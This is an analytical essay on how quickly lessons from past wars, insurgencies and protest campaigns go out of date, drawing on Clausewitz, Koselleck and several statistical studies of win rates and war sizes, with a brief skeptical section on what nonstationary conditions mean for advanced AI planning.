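# The shelf life of historical lessons about conflict and politics, and what advanced AI does to it

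## What does it mean for a historical lesson to go out of date?

Soldiers, politicians and scholars study past wars and political struggles for guidance about later ones. A lesson is a claim that a certain action, such as a type of attack or a concession, is likely to produce a certain result. It can be right when someone first draws it but mislead a later reader because the conditions behind it have changed. Those conditions make up the strategic environment, which consists of the actors, weapons, institutions and rules that together determine which actions succeed in conflict and politics. A lesson's shelf life is how long it remains a better guide than having no lesson.

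### Changing odds

A process is stationary if the odds that govern it stay the same over time, and nonstationary if they change. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, someone who watches a thousand tosses will see about 700 heads and learn to bet on heads, which is good advice as long as the coin keeps its bias. If the coin then starts to wear down, so that the chance of heads falls by a tenth of a percentage point with each toss, the chance will be 50 per cent after 200 tosses. Betting on heads will then be no better than guessing, so the lesson has a shelf life of 200 tosses.

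If somebody instead swaps the coin for one that lands heads only 30 per cent of the time, the shelf life ends immediately, though the observer may take a long time to notice. An observer who goes by the average of every toss so far will need about 1,000 tosses of the new coin before that average falls to half. Until then, the observer keeps betting on heads and loses 70 per cent of the bets.

The worn coin is a case of drift, a gradual change in the odds. The swapped coin is a break, a sudden and lasting change. In war, the slow improvement of firearms that cost cavalry its place as the most important arm was drift, while the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945 may have been a break. (A changepoint is a date at which a statistical test finds that the pattern in a series of data changed.)

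Unlike a coin, an adversary can learn what worked and counter it, and the change this causes is called opponent adaptation. For example, if a garrison loses an outpost to a night attack and doubles its sentries, the next night attack is more likely to fail. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued in *On War* (1832) that this set war apart from the mechanical arts. He wrote that war acts on "a living and reacting force", and he thought that people who looked in it for laws like those of dead matter were bound to go wrong.

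Machine-learning researchers describe this more formally, though they use the word "drift" more loosely. *The Window Dilemma* (2026), a paper on detecting change in data streams, treats each observation at moment i as coming from a distribution D<sub>i</sub>. "Concept drift" has occurred if D<sub>i</sub> ≠ D<sub>j</sub> for some pair of moments, whether the change was abrupt, gradual or recurring, like the difference between weekday and weekend traffic. The paper also separates a change in P(Y|X), the chance of an outcome given the circumstances, from a change in P(X), how often those circumstances arise. The same distinction applies to strategy. If P(Y|X) changes, a manoeuvre that used to win in a given situation now loses, and the lesson has become false. If only P(X) changes, the manoeuvre would still win but the situation hardly ever comes up, so the lesson is still true but rarely useful.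 If the old conditions return, a discarded lesson may become sound again.

### Base rates and the choice of cases

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of a given kind. The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the current one. Suppose a historian counts 40 sieges and finds that the town surrendered in 30 of them, a base rate of 75 per cent. In ten of the 40, an army allied with the town was close enough to relieve it, and only three of those ten towns surrendered, a base rate of 30 per cent. A commander about to besiege a town with a relieving army nearby could use either figure, and the two support opposite decisions. The smaller class looks like the better match, but it has only ten cases, and a still closer match would have fewer.

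Every lesson from history involves this choice, even when nobody has put the lesson into numbers. Anyone who draws a lesson picks a class of past cases and assumes that its odds still hold. A politician who warns of "another Munich", referring to the 1938 conference where Britain and France gave way to Hitler, puts the present dispute in a class of confrontations with expansionist dictators. Much of the disagreement over what AI will do to the world is also about which past cases, if any, belong in the same class as AI.

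Clausewitz described the same reasoning without the modern terms. He wrote that an army following a fixed method has to assume that the cases it meets are essentially alike, and that it relies on their "average probability". He thought this was sensible for junior officers, who make many small decisions with errors that roughly cancel out, but poorly suited to high command, because a war depends on a few large decisions that each differ from the last. He contrasted mowing a field, where nobody looks at the single stalk, with felling large trees, where the axe has to suit the lean of each trunk.

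### Clausewitz on how far back to look

Clausewitz had seen a lesson fail in a war he fought in. Frederick the Great of Prussia won battles in the middle of the eighteenth century with the oblique order, in which an army holds back one wing and concentrates its attack on one end of the enemy's line. His generals and the next generation used it out of habit. In October 1806 several Prussian commanders tried it against Napoleon's forces in the fighting around Jena and, in Clausewitz's account, ruined their army more completely than any army before it. Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works* recounts that Clausewitz, then a captain, had gone to war as confident in Frederick's legacy as most of his fellow officers. The French captured him two weeks after the defeat, and Prussia lost half its population and territory in the peace settlement.

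He blamed the disaster partly on gradual change. A way of fighting that starts in one special case "easily outlives itself", because people keep using it while circumstances change too slowly for them to notice. He also blamed plain stupidity, and a single campaign isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

In Book II, chapter 6 of *On War*, on the use of historical examples, Clausewitz came close to putting a number on their shelf life. He judged that only wars since the War of the Austrian Succession were still considerably similar to those of his own day, at least in armament. That war began in 1740 and he was writing in the 1820s, so the span is roughly 85 years. He excluded the War of the Spanish Succession, a generation earlier, because firearms were less developed then and cavalry was still the most important arm. He thought examples became less useful the further back they came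 from, and he called those from the ancient world the most useless.

He had two reasons for this. The first was that the ancients fought under different conditions, which is nonstationarity. The second was that the record loses detail with age, like a darkened picture in which only the large masses remain visible and so look more important than they were. Detail would fade even if war never changed, and a better archive would help only with this second problem.

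Clausewitz still used older cases, however. He thought they were good evidence about general relations, though not about anything that depended on minute detail or on methods that had since changed. He observed that little is known about the tactics the Swiss used against the Austrians and Burgundians, yet their battles clearly show that good infantry could beat the best cavalry. He valued an example from the Second Punic War, two thousand years before his time, even more. While Hannibal's army was still in Italy, the Romans defended themselves indirectly by attacking the Carthaginian possessions in Spain and Africa. Clausewitz found this instructive because the general relations of the states and armies were well enough known.

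A more specific lesson tends to have a shorter shelf life because it depends on more conditions, any of which may lapse. Suppose each condition has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a generation, independently of the others. A lesson that needs two conditions then has an 81 per cent chance of surviving, and one that needs ten has about a 35 per cent chance. Real conditions are not independent, and one upheaval can end many at once, but lessons that need more conditions are still generally less likely to last. The lessons that last longest rest on a structural relation, a cause-and-effect link that should hold even when the surrounding conditions change. A plausible example is that an army far from home suffers when its enemy attacks its home base.

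The oblique order fits the principle, and it also shows that 85 years was too long for some purposes. Frederick's Seven Years War (1756–63) falls well inside the period that Clausewitz considered similar in armament. The weapons of 1806 were still much like Frederick's, but the French Revolution had changed who fought and how energetically, and a battle drill was specific enough to be affected by that change.

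Whether a lesson goes out of date also depends on what the example is for. Clausewitz accepted that a historical case may only explain an idea or show how it applies, and that its accuracy is then secondary. Such examples can hardly expire. A case may also prove that something is possible, which takes only one undoubted fact. Deriving a general rule is far more demanding, and here he distrusted long lists of cases, because if one person lists a dozen battles lost by attacking in separate converging columns, another can list a dozen won the same way. He preferred one thoroughly analysed example to ten treated superficially. Thorough analysis also makes it easier to tell when a lesson has expired, since someone who has traced how a manoeuvre produced its result knows which conditions it relied on and has some chance of noticing when they are gone.

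### Is a lasting lesson worth having?

The historian Joseph Stieb (2024) argues in *History Has No Lessons for You* that highly specific lessons are of little use in new cases, while lessons general enough to carry over are usually too banal to require history. His examples also show that a lesson can fail for reasons other than age. After the American troop surge of 2007 in Iraq had some success, its advocates pressed for the same kind of counter-insurgency in Afghanistan. Little time had passed, but Iraq had an urban insurgency in a modernised society, whereas Afghanistan had a dispersed rural one with a safe haven across a badly governed border. The surge had also depended on Sunni communities turning against al-Qaeda at the same time. The advocates chose the wrong reference class, which would have been a mistake even if conditions had not changed over time.

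Stieb adds that the lessons of history often contradict each other. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the lesson of Munich was to strike the aggressor early and the lesson of Vietnam was to stay out. He thinks neither was much help, since both had some merit.

This is a fair warning about slogans, but some lessons avoid both extremes. The Roman lesson, to strike an invader's distant possessions while the invader is still in one's own country, does not depend on how legions were armed, and it is too specific to be a platitude. Stieb also leaves room for lessons that policymakers hold in "cautious, probabilistic terms" and adjust for differences of context. This amounts to using base rates while checking that the reference class fits.

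### Koselleck and Thucydides

For about two thousand years, educated Europeans took it for granted that history was *magistra vitae*, Cicero's phrase for "life's teacher". In *Historia Magistra Vitae* (2004), the German historian Reinhart Koselleck argued that modern change dissolved this idea. He held that history could instruct people only while conditions stayed fundamentally the same, in effect an assumption of stationarity, and that until the eighteenth century they changed so slowly that old examples remained useful.

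Koselleck found that from about 1750 German writers began to replace the word *Historie*, an account from which readers could take examples, with *Geschichte*, which came to mean history as a single process that never repeats itself. The French Revolution then seemed to go beyond all earlier experience. When Chateaubriand was comparing it with older revolutions in 1797, he found that what he wrote during the day was out of date by night. A century later the American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration, which held that change comes ever faster, so a teacher can at most hope to train the mind to react.

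Koselleck opens with a story from Prussia in 1811. When an official argued for issuing paper money, his colleague Friedrich von Raumer told him that Thucydides had described the evils of too much paper money in Athens. Thucydides had written no such thing, since paper money didn't exist in antiquity, but the official gave way to avoid looking uneducated.

Most of this evidence concerns what educated people wrote and believed. It shows that confidence in historical lessons fell, but not whether, or by how much, the odds in war and politics changed. The doubt was not entirely new either. Frederick the Great ended his memoir of the Seven Years War by complaining that examples teach no one, though his successors got into trouble in 1806 because they followed his example too closely. But if Adams was right about acceleration, Clausewitz's window of 85 years would be too long for later readers,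 and the useful window would keep shrinking.

The real Thucydides, who wrote about the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC, took the opposing view. In *On the writing of history*, he offers his work to readers who want knowledge of the past to help them interpret the future, which in human affairs "must resemble if it does not reflect it". He meant it as "a possession for all time". He gives the reason in *The Civil War at Corcyra*, where he says that the sufferings revolution brought on the Greek cities would recur as long as human nature stayed the same, though their severity would vary from case to case.

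Thucydides's claim holds only while human nature stays constant, so it would no longer cover every actor if some of them were machines. It also allows the details to vary. In the same passage, he reports that the cities where revolution arrived late had heard what was done elsewhere and went to greater extremes, so the odds of atrocity were shifting even within his own war. He and Clausewitz nearly agree that the general pattern lasts while the particulars change. Koselleck later moved toward this view. Hoffmann and Franzel's *Translating Koselleck* explains that he came to picture history as layers that change at different speeds, with some structures repeating even in modern times.

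### Why this matters for AI

A chess program can practise under the same rules that will govern its next match, but a system that learns war or politics from records has no guarantee that the same patterns will hold in the future. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually train a model once on a fixed set of data and then expect the future to resemble it. The problem can arise even under fixed rules. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that when several programs learn side by side, each one faces shifting odds because the others keep changing their play. In a game, though, the program can play more rounds against the opponents as they now are. This bears on the claim that advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best humans across most intellectual work,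 could out-plan everyone else and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Such an AI could practise in simulated wars, but the people or programs that built the simulation would have had to guess the odds.

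## How much have the odds in war and politics changed, and why?

Political scientists have compiled long lists of wars, rebellions and protest campaigns, recording who won each. These lists give base rates for victory, and comparing those rates across periods is the most direct way to see whether the odds have changed. In several of the lists, a side that used to win most of the time now wins about half as often. Scholars disagree about whether the main cause is new technology, new institutions or learning by opponents.

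Every win rate depends on which contests the researchers counted and what they called a win. Draws cause the most trouble, because many researchers treat a drawn war as a failure for the side they are tracking.

### Strong states against weak ones

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied the wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger than the other. He measured power crudely, by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the strong side's total, since great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which that side was still at least five times as powerful. The American war in Vietnam qualifies, at about 53 to 1. The wars also had to average 1,000 battle deaths a year. He counted stalemates and unfinished conflicts as defeats for the strong side.

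The 2005 book in which Arreguín-Toft expanded this work breaks the results down by half-century:

| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 30 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 62 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 28 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 21 | 48.8% |

In the nineteenth century the strong side won 92 of 112 such wars, or 82 per cent, so someone who studied that period would have learned to bet on the strong side. That was still good advice between 1900 and 1949, though less reliable than the nineteenth-century record suggested. After 1950, betting on the strong side was no better than tossing a coin.

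(Later summaries sometimes garble the last row. Toft (2017) wrote that strong states lost more of these wars than they won after 1950, and in the same sentence put their losses at 45 per cent. The figure in the book is 51.2 per cent.)

The number of wars in each period is small. The last two periods differ by only seven victories, so recoding a few disputed wars could considerably alter the change between them, but could hardly alter the overall decline from 88 to 49 per cent. Arreguín-Toft found the same overall trend when he divided the wars into ten-year or five-year periods.

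The book considers several possible reasons. Modern rifles and other small arms may have reached peoples who had once faced European armies without them. Nationalism may have made conquered populations more stubborn. Authoritarian states may fight small wars more effectively because they can ignore their own public, and there were fewer authoritarian great powers after 1945. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union armed each other's enemies, so some of the weak sides may not really have been weak. Arreguín-Toft himself thinks the weak learned to choose better strategies.

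### Technology: armies that lost touch with the population

One technological explanation for why governments now beat insurgents less often is that armies adopted trucks and tanks. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. In each, the rebels used guerrilla methods and at least 1,000 people died in battle, with at least 100 casualties on each side. A government wins if it destroys the rebel organisation or ends the war without making political concessions. Great powers won nearly 81 per cent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. Other governments won 80 per cent before and 33 per cent after.

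A government that ends a rebellion by making concessions does not win under this definition. Djibouti ended a rebellion in 1994 by giving two rebel leaders cabinet seats, which Lyall and Wilson code as a draw. Some of the fall in victories may therefore come from governments becoming more willing to settle rather than worse at fighting. Lyall and Wilson also suspect that they missed nineteenth-century rebellions whose participants the state wiped out, but adding those would make the fall steeper.

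They trace the change to how armies get their supplies. Until the First World War, armies bought, requisitioned or looted most of what they needed from the people around them. Soldiers who did this every day learned the local languages and feuds, and found out who might collaborate. They were often brutal, but they knew whom to punish and whom to reward. A mechanised army needs fuel and spare parts that villages can't provide, so it brings its supplies from home and lives on large bases. It also has fewer infantrymen, because many of its soldiers operate and repair machines. It therefore struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders, and when it harms bystanders it drives them towards the insurgents.

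Comparing the two eras can't establish this on its own, because much besides transport changed after 1917, when Lyall and Wilson say mechanised war began. They admit the date is a blunt indicator. They estimate that the shift between eras cut a government's chance of victory by 89 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 33 to 155 per cent. A probability can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so the size of that estimate deserves little trust.

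Comparisons within each era are more useful. Before 1918, some armies began to bring in supplies by rail, which reduced their contact with local people, but they still had no tanks or trucks. These armies did somewhat worse than those that lived entirely off the land, as the theory predicts, but the difference could be due to chance. After 1918, Lyall and Wilson could measure mechanisation directly, as the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before each war. The most mechanised quarter of armies were roughly half as likely to win as the least mechanised quarter, after allowing for foreign support, occupation, terrain and other factors. The range for this reduction is also wide, from 7 to 89 per cent, but it excludes zero. In Vietnam, hamlets guarded by US Marines, who were light infantry and stayed put, also appeared more politically reliable than similar hamlets guarded by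 mechanised Army units.

Most of the great powers' nineteenth-century victories over insurgents came in colonies or on colonial frontiers. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013), Paul MacDonald argues that their record declined more because the politics of colonial rule changed than because of how their armies moved. If he is right, taking away a British brigade's vehicles in 1955 would not have restored the odds a British column had in 1880, because the two forces were doing different political jobs.

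Lyall and Wilson's own results give this view some support. After 1918, a foreign occupier had a 59 per cent lower chance of victory than a government fighting at home. They found no such handicap before 1918, as one would expect if nationalism and demands for independence had come to matter more. But the earlier estimate is so imprecise that it can't rule out a handicap of the same size. Foreign help for the rebels had a larger effect than mechanisation. From 1918 to 2005, a government facing rebels who had both outside aid and a refuge across the border was 87 per cent less likely to win than one facing rebels who had neither.

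Colonial politics does not easily explain why governments that were not great powers also did worse against rebels. Many of them had no colonies, yet their record fell just as far. But the comparison over time is less reliable because the list of such governments changed completely as empires broke up and dozens of poor new states inherited rebellions. The case for mechanisation is stronger as an explanation of why some armies have done better than others since 1918 than of why the overall record fell, because vehicles, nationalism and decolonisation spread in the same decades, making it hard to separate their effects.

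The old strategic rule that power wins may also have become less reliable against insurgencies. Lyall and Wilson found that before 1918, governments with a larger share of the world's military and economic strength were more likely to defeat an insurgency. After 1918, they found no clear link. They describe the relationship as severed, but the margins of error around the two estimates overlap, so it may only have weakened. Either way, the change would be in P(Y|X), the odds of winning at a given level of strength, and not merely in how often strong governments faced insurgents.

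Armies mechanised because of what they learned in the First World War, when infantry died in unprecedented numbers and massed vehicles, aircraft and artillery offered a way to survive and advance. The Second World War seemed to confirm the lesson, and it was a good one for wars between large armies. Governments then applied it to all kinds of war. Some of the largest tank fleets ended up in countries such as Angola and Yemen, which had little industry and whose main enemies were rebels. Lyall and Wilson think such states copied the great powers largely because vehicles had become the mark of a modern army. Decades of defeats by guerrillas did not change this. The problem was mainly that governments applied the lesson to a kind of war it was not drawn from, rather than that it had gone out of date.

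### Institutions: starting wars and keeping the winnings

States that start wars against other states also win less often than they used to. Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?* covers the 79 interstate wars between 1815 and 1991 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The initiator won 73 per cent of the 32 wars up to 1900 and 43 per cent of the 47 wars after that. In the 23 wars since 1945, the figure was 33 per cent.

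Deciding who started a war is surprisingly hard. One standard database names whichever state took the first militarised action, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mostly went by which state wanted to overturn the existing situation, which correctly identifies Germany. They also tried four other combinations of rules for identifying initiators and winners. Under every one, the initiators' win rate fell by 18 to 28 percentage points after 1900.

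Much of the fall in initiators' victories is due to a rise in draws. Lindley and Schildkraut averaged two databases. In the one that records a winner more often, the initiator's share of victories dropped by 43 percentage points between the nineteenth century and the period after 1945, while its share of defeats rose by only 17. The other 26 points are draws, and that database contains no draws before 1920. Initiators still lost fewer than half of the wars after 1945 (39 per cent), and many of the rest ended without a clear winner.

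The measured decline in initiators' success also depends on the starting date. Lindley and Schildkraut cite an earlier count by Wang and Ray (1994) of more than a hundred great-power wars since 1495, in which initiators won 56, 52, 53, 74 and 67 per cent of the time in successive centuries. The nineteenth-century rate was unusually high, so a study that begins in 1815 begins near the peak. Initiators still won two-thirds of great-power wars in the twentieth century, and their success rate falls to one-third only when the count includes smaller states and is limited to the years since 1945.

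Lindley and Schildkraut attribute the fall to bad judgement. They assume that a state starts a war to win it, so a failure to win means its leaders miscalculated. This can't hold for every case. Many historians think that Anwar Sadat of Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting to win on the battlefield, to force negotiations over land Egypt had lost in 1967. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that he would still have preferred a victory, and that nobody argues that most initiators now want to lose. They also found that states kept starting wars at a steady rate after 1920 while their chances of winning fell, and concluded that states were not learning that starting wars no longer benefited them.

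But the win rate could also fall even if leaders judged as well as ever. In 1850 a ruler could attack a weak neighbour and expect to keep whatever he took. If later rulers had fewer such chances, because weak states had gained protectors or other governments refused to recognise conquests, there would have been fewer easy wars, and the remaining wars would have been harder to win on average. Institutions could have reduced those chances, above all the rule that no state may take another's territory by force.

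Mark Zacher made the classic case that this rule affects what states do in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). By his count, about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 per cent of those between 1945 and 2000. The risk of a state being eliminated by force also fell after 1945 to its lowest level in two hundred years, according to work by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal that Lyall and Wilson cite. She links this to a norm against conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a large coalition drove it out within months.

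Dan Altman disputes much of this in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020). He collected attempts to seize territory whether or not they led to war, including many that a list of wars leaves out. Attempts to conquer entire states did become rare, but attempts to take part of a state stayed far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often grabbed a small piece of land quickly and tried to avoid a war over it. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the owner is less likely to fight.

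Altman infers that the constraint in practice is on aggression likely to cause a war, and that taking land as such is less restricted than the norm suggests. If other governments refused to tolerate any conquest, small seizures should have declined along with large ones, but he finds that the safest kinds did not. A defender of the norm could answer that states now take only small pieces of land because they expect a strong reaction to anything bigger. Both accounts fit the near disappearance of large conquests, as do explanations that credit American power or nuclear weapons.

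Wars of conquest have become much rarer, but small, quick land grabs have not, so a government estimating whether its neighbour might seize a border district will get opposite answers depending on which it uses as the reference class. Russia has recently done both. It took Crimea in 2014 with little fighting, then launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 and claimed four more Ukrainian provinces. The invasion shows that the norm against conquest can fail badly, though it may still restrain other states after one large state breaks it.

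### Opponents who learn

Arreguín-Toft explains why strong states win less often than they used to mainly by what their enemies learned. He divides strategies into direct ones, which aim to destroy the other side's armed forces, and indirect ones, which aim to break its will. Indirect strategies include guerrilla warfare, terror against civilians and most strategic bombing. When both sides use the same approach, the strong side can use its extra power to full effect and tends to win quickly. When the approaches differ, the weak side can avoid that power, the war drags on, and people in the strong state lose patience. In his data, strong states won 76 per cent of wars in which the approaches matched but only 37 per cent of those in which they differed, which also lasted nearly twice as long.

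After 1945, he argues, the two sides learned from different wars. The great powers and their allies built armies for fast mechanised campaigns on the German model. Rebels in Vietnam, Algeria, Cuba and elsewhere copied the guerrilla war that Mao Zedong had won in China. The share of mismatched wars rose from 5.9 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2 per cent after 1950.

The rise in mismatches is too small to explain the whole decline in strong states' win rate. Suppose strong states had always won 76 per cent of matched wars and 37 per cent of mismatched ones. The growing share of mismatches would then have lowered their overall win rate from about 74 to 67 per cent, but the real rate fell from 88 to 49. Something else must have made strong states less likely to win wars of a given type. Arreguín-Toft reduced each war to a single match-up even if it had several phases,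 so his count may miss some of the learning. Even so, his theory seems to explain who wins a particular war better than it explains the trend.

This learning is easy to see in individual wars. In 1965 and 1966, North Vietnamese regular units fought pitched battles against American forces and lost nearly all of them. Their leaders studied the results and concluded that their troops could not survive American firepower and manoeuvre in the open. They taught the troops to get so close, so fast, that the Americans could not call in aircraft or artillery without hitting their own men. They also moved resources into the guerrilla campaign in the south. An American officer who relied on accurate lessons from the battles of 1965 would therefore have expected too many more like them.

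In Ukraine, opponents have adapted much faster. The American Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself to a target by satellite navigation. Ukrainian gunners at first used it to destroy guns and armoured vehicles at long range, but Russian forces then jammed the satellite signals. In *Too Critical to Fail*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Patt (2024) gave the usually quoted figures: the shells hit their targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them, and 6 per cent after six weeks. If the hit rate fell by the same proportion each day, it halved about every twelve days.

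Ukraine's own assessments, in confidential military documents obtained by the Washington Post, describe a slower fall, from a hit rate of over 50 per cent in early 2023 to below 10 per cent after several months. The assessors relied on direct visual observation, and they warned that gunners fired far fewer shells in the later period and that nobody saw where many of them landed. The two accounts end at nearly the same hit rate but disagree about whether the fall took six weeks or several months. That difference matters to anyone planning how often to update a weapon, and these figures don't show which is right.

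The documents attribute Excalibur's decline to jamming, which almost certainly caused much of it, but other factors may have contributed. The Post also reports that other Western guided shells became less effective, including some that don't use satellite navigation, and that the reason is unclear. Gunners had also begun to avoid Excalibur because it took a long time to program.

Both sides adapted. Ukraine received American guided bombs called JDAMs in February 2023, and their accuracy fell within weeks. The makers delivered a version more resistant to jamming in May, but Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July, though it was above 60 per cent for much of the year. A smaller bomb, the GBU-39, kept hitting nearly 90 per cent of its targets. British Storm Shadow missiles also resisted jamming fairly well, because they can navigate by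 comparing the ground below with a stored map. A lesson about one shell lasted weeks or months, but the more general lesson that a weapon depending on a single signal is in trouble once the enemy can block it held throughout.

Patt told the House committee that a new weapon in Ukraine reaches its peak only about two weeks before countermeasures appear, and that a radio lasts about three months before it has to be reprogrammed or replaced. Ukrainian officials gave a longer estimate, expecting the weapons that worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year. By 2025 both armies were flying drones steered through a fibre-optic cable that unspooled behind them, so there was no radio link to jam.

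American officials now talk as if this pace were normal. At a June 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Army Force Modernization*, Senator Kevin Cramer said that the battlefield was changing "in days or months rather than decades". Senator Mark Kelly recalled visiting an underground factory in Ukraine about 15 months earlier that made drones with a range of over 800 kilometres, and he believed that the range had since passed 1,000. Lieutenant General Edmond Brown said that the US Army had recently changed the requirements for a weapon in a week, a step that usually takes nine months. These are impressions from people with a stake in the subject, and they aren't backed by hit rates. But if Patt is even roughly right, the enemy would change the conditions several times before a nine-month process had finished specifying a weapon for them.

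### Protest movements and the governments they face

Nonviolent campaigns show a similar reversal. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) identified 325 campaigns since 1900 that relied overwhelmingly on unarmed methods, such as strikes and demonstrations, to try to remove a national leadership or win independence. Chenoweth counts a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak. From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, with a high of 65 per cent in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded.

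Chenoweth thinks that the most convincing explanation for why popular movements now succeed less often lies in the movements themselves, but accepts that governments may also have become better at undermining them. The revolutions of 1989 took many governments by surprise, and later rulers could study them. Autocrats now infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence before they have broad support. Chenoweth gives less credit to the idea that the surviving regimes are tougher, since observers tend to call a regime immovable until it falls and weak afterwards. Blaming the US retreat from promoting democracy also overstates how much the country ever did for such movements, given how many dictators it helped to install.

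The average nonviolent campaign at its peak drew 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but 1.3 per cent after 2010. More than half of recent nonviolent movements have had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades, and such fringes tend to scare off supporters and give the police an excuse to crack down. Organisers also rely more on street demonstrations, which are easy to call at short notice on social media, and less on general strikes, which take longer to prepare but disrupt a government more.

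These facts don't rule out that governments have learned, because the two explanations overlap. If police agents provoke violence, the government is partly responsible for the violent fringe. Digital organising also makes surveillance easier, and fear of arrest may be one reason crowds are smaller. Easy organising may also have added weaker campaigns to the count. Activists launched 96 nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019, compared with 60 in the decade before, and some of the extra campaigns may be ones that nobody would have attempted in 1990.

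Armed campaigns have done even worse than nonviolent ones. Only 8 per cent of them have succeeded since 2010, and their success rate has been falling since the 1970s. Too many marches and too few strikes can't explain that decline. It suggests that governments have become harder to overthrow by any means, and that learning by governments, or at least some broader change in the power of states, explains more than Chenoweth allows.

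This seems to contradict Lyall and Wilson, who found that governments became less likely to defeat insurgencies over the twentieth century. Different definitions of success explain at least part of the disagreement. Lyall and Wilson don't count a war as a government win if the government makes any political concession, while Chenoweth counts a rebellion as a full success only if the rebels overthrow the government or gain independence. If more wars end in partial settlements, governments do worse on the first measure and rebels do worse on the second, so the same wars can support both findings.

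More recently, the Nonviolent Action Lab, a Harvard research group where Chenoweth works, reported that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The Lab's figure covers only pro-democracy movements, while some of the successes in Chenoweth's list had other aims, so it doesn't show that the success rate has dropped from 34 per cent to 10 per cent since 2020.

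### When the cause is in dispute

For someone who wants to use an old lesson, the cause of a change matters more than its date. The fall from 81 to 40 per cent fits both mechanisation and MacDonald's account of colonial politics, but the two explanations have different implications for a colonial officer's handbook from the 1890s on fighting guerrillas. If mechanisation explains why governments began to lose, much of the handbook is still sound, and an army could recover some of its old success by putting infantry on foot among the population for long periods. If MacDonald is right, the same advice could lead an army into a long and hopeless occupation.

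Activists have the same problem with the methods that worked in 1989. Chenoweth's explanation implies that patient organising, large numbers and strict nonviolence would still bring good odds, and that recent movements have mostly failed to use them. If governments have learned to defeat those methods, a movement that uses them perfectly may still lose. New campaigns would give some evidence, but slowly, because a country seldom has more than a few in a generation, and its government will also learn from each one.

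## Can a real change be told apart from chance?

Evidence about large wars accumulates even more slowly than evidence about protest campaigns. A study of win rates can count each war once, as a win or a loss, so no single war dominates the result, and about 200 wars are enough to show clearly that strong states win less often than they used to. It is much harder to tell whether war itself has become rarer or less deadly, because large wars are few and one can kill more people than a hundred small ones. Scholars still disagree about whether the absence of another world war since 1945 reflects a change in the odds or luck.

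### A few wars account for most of the deaths

In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb examined 565 armed conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties among soldiers and civilians. The median was 40,000 casualties, but the average was more than a million. Three-quarters of the conflicts had fewer than 182,000, so the deadliest quarter must account for at least 87 per cent of all casualties.

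Statisticians call data like this heavy-tailed. Human heights are not heavy-tailed, because once a thousand adults have been measured, the next one will barely change the average. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset imagines a United States where the average height is the same as now but heights are distributed like war deaths. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people, then a giant who sharply changes the average. In the same way, a long run of small wars is weak evidence that large ones have stopped.

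The distribution is a power law, in which the chance of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x<sup>−α</sup>. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset estimates α at 1.53, which makes wars with at least 100,000 battle deaths only about 3.4 times as rare as wars with at least 10,000. In theory, when α is below 2, the average number of deaths per war never converges, however many wars are recorded. The true average is finite because a war can't kill more people than there are. But Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimate that it is at least one and a half times the recorded average. The worst events are so rare that even two thousand years of records probably contain too few of them for the recorded average to match the true one.

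### Is the long peace a run of luck?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period since 1945 the "long peace", and the psychologist Steven Pinker later presented it as part of a long decline in violence. The English historian H. T. Buckle made a similar claim in 1858, which Cirillo and Taleb quote. He wrote that war was steadily declining and pointed to nearly forty years of peace, but both world wars took place within the next hundred years.

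Clauset tested whether chance alone could explain the long peace, using the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. His null hypothesis, the assumption of no change that a test tries to refute, was a stationary model proposed by Lewis Fry Richardson. In this model, wars begin at a constant average rate, here one every 1.91 years, and the size of each is drawn at random from the same heavy-tailed distribution. Clauset then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates but drawing new sizes, to see how often a similar peace occurred.

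He counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. His counts give these averages:

| Period | Large wars begun | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–39 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so a peace like the real one is common even when the odds of war don't change. A cluster of large wars like that of 1914–39 appeared in 11 per cent.

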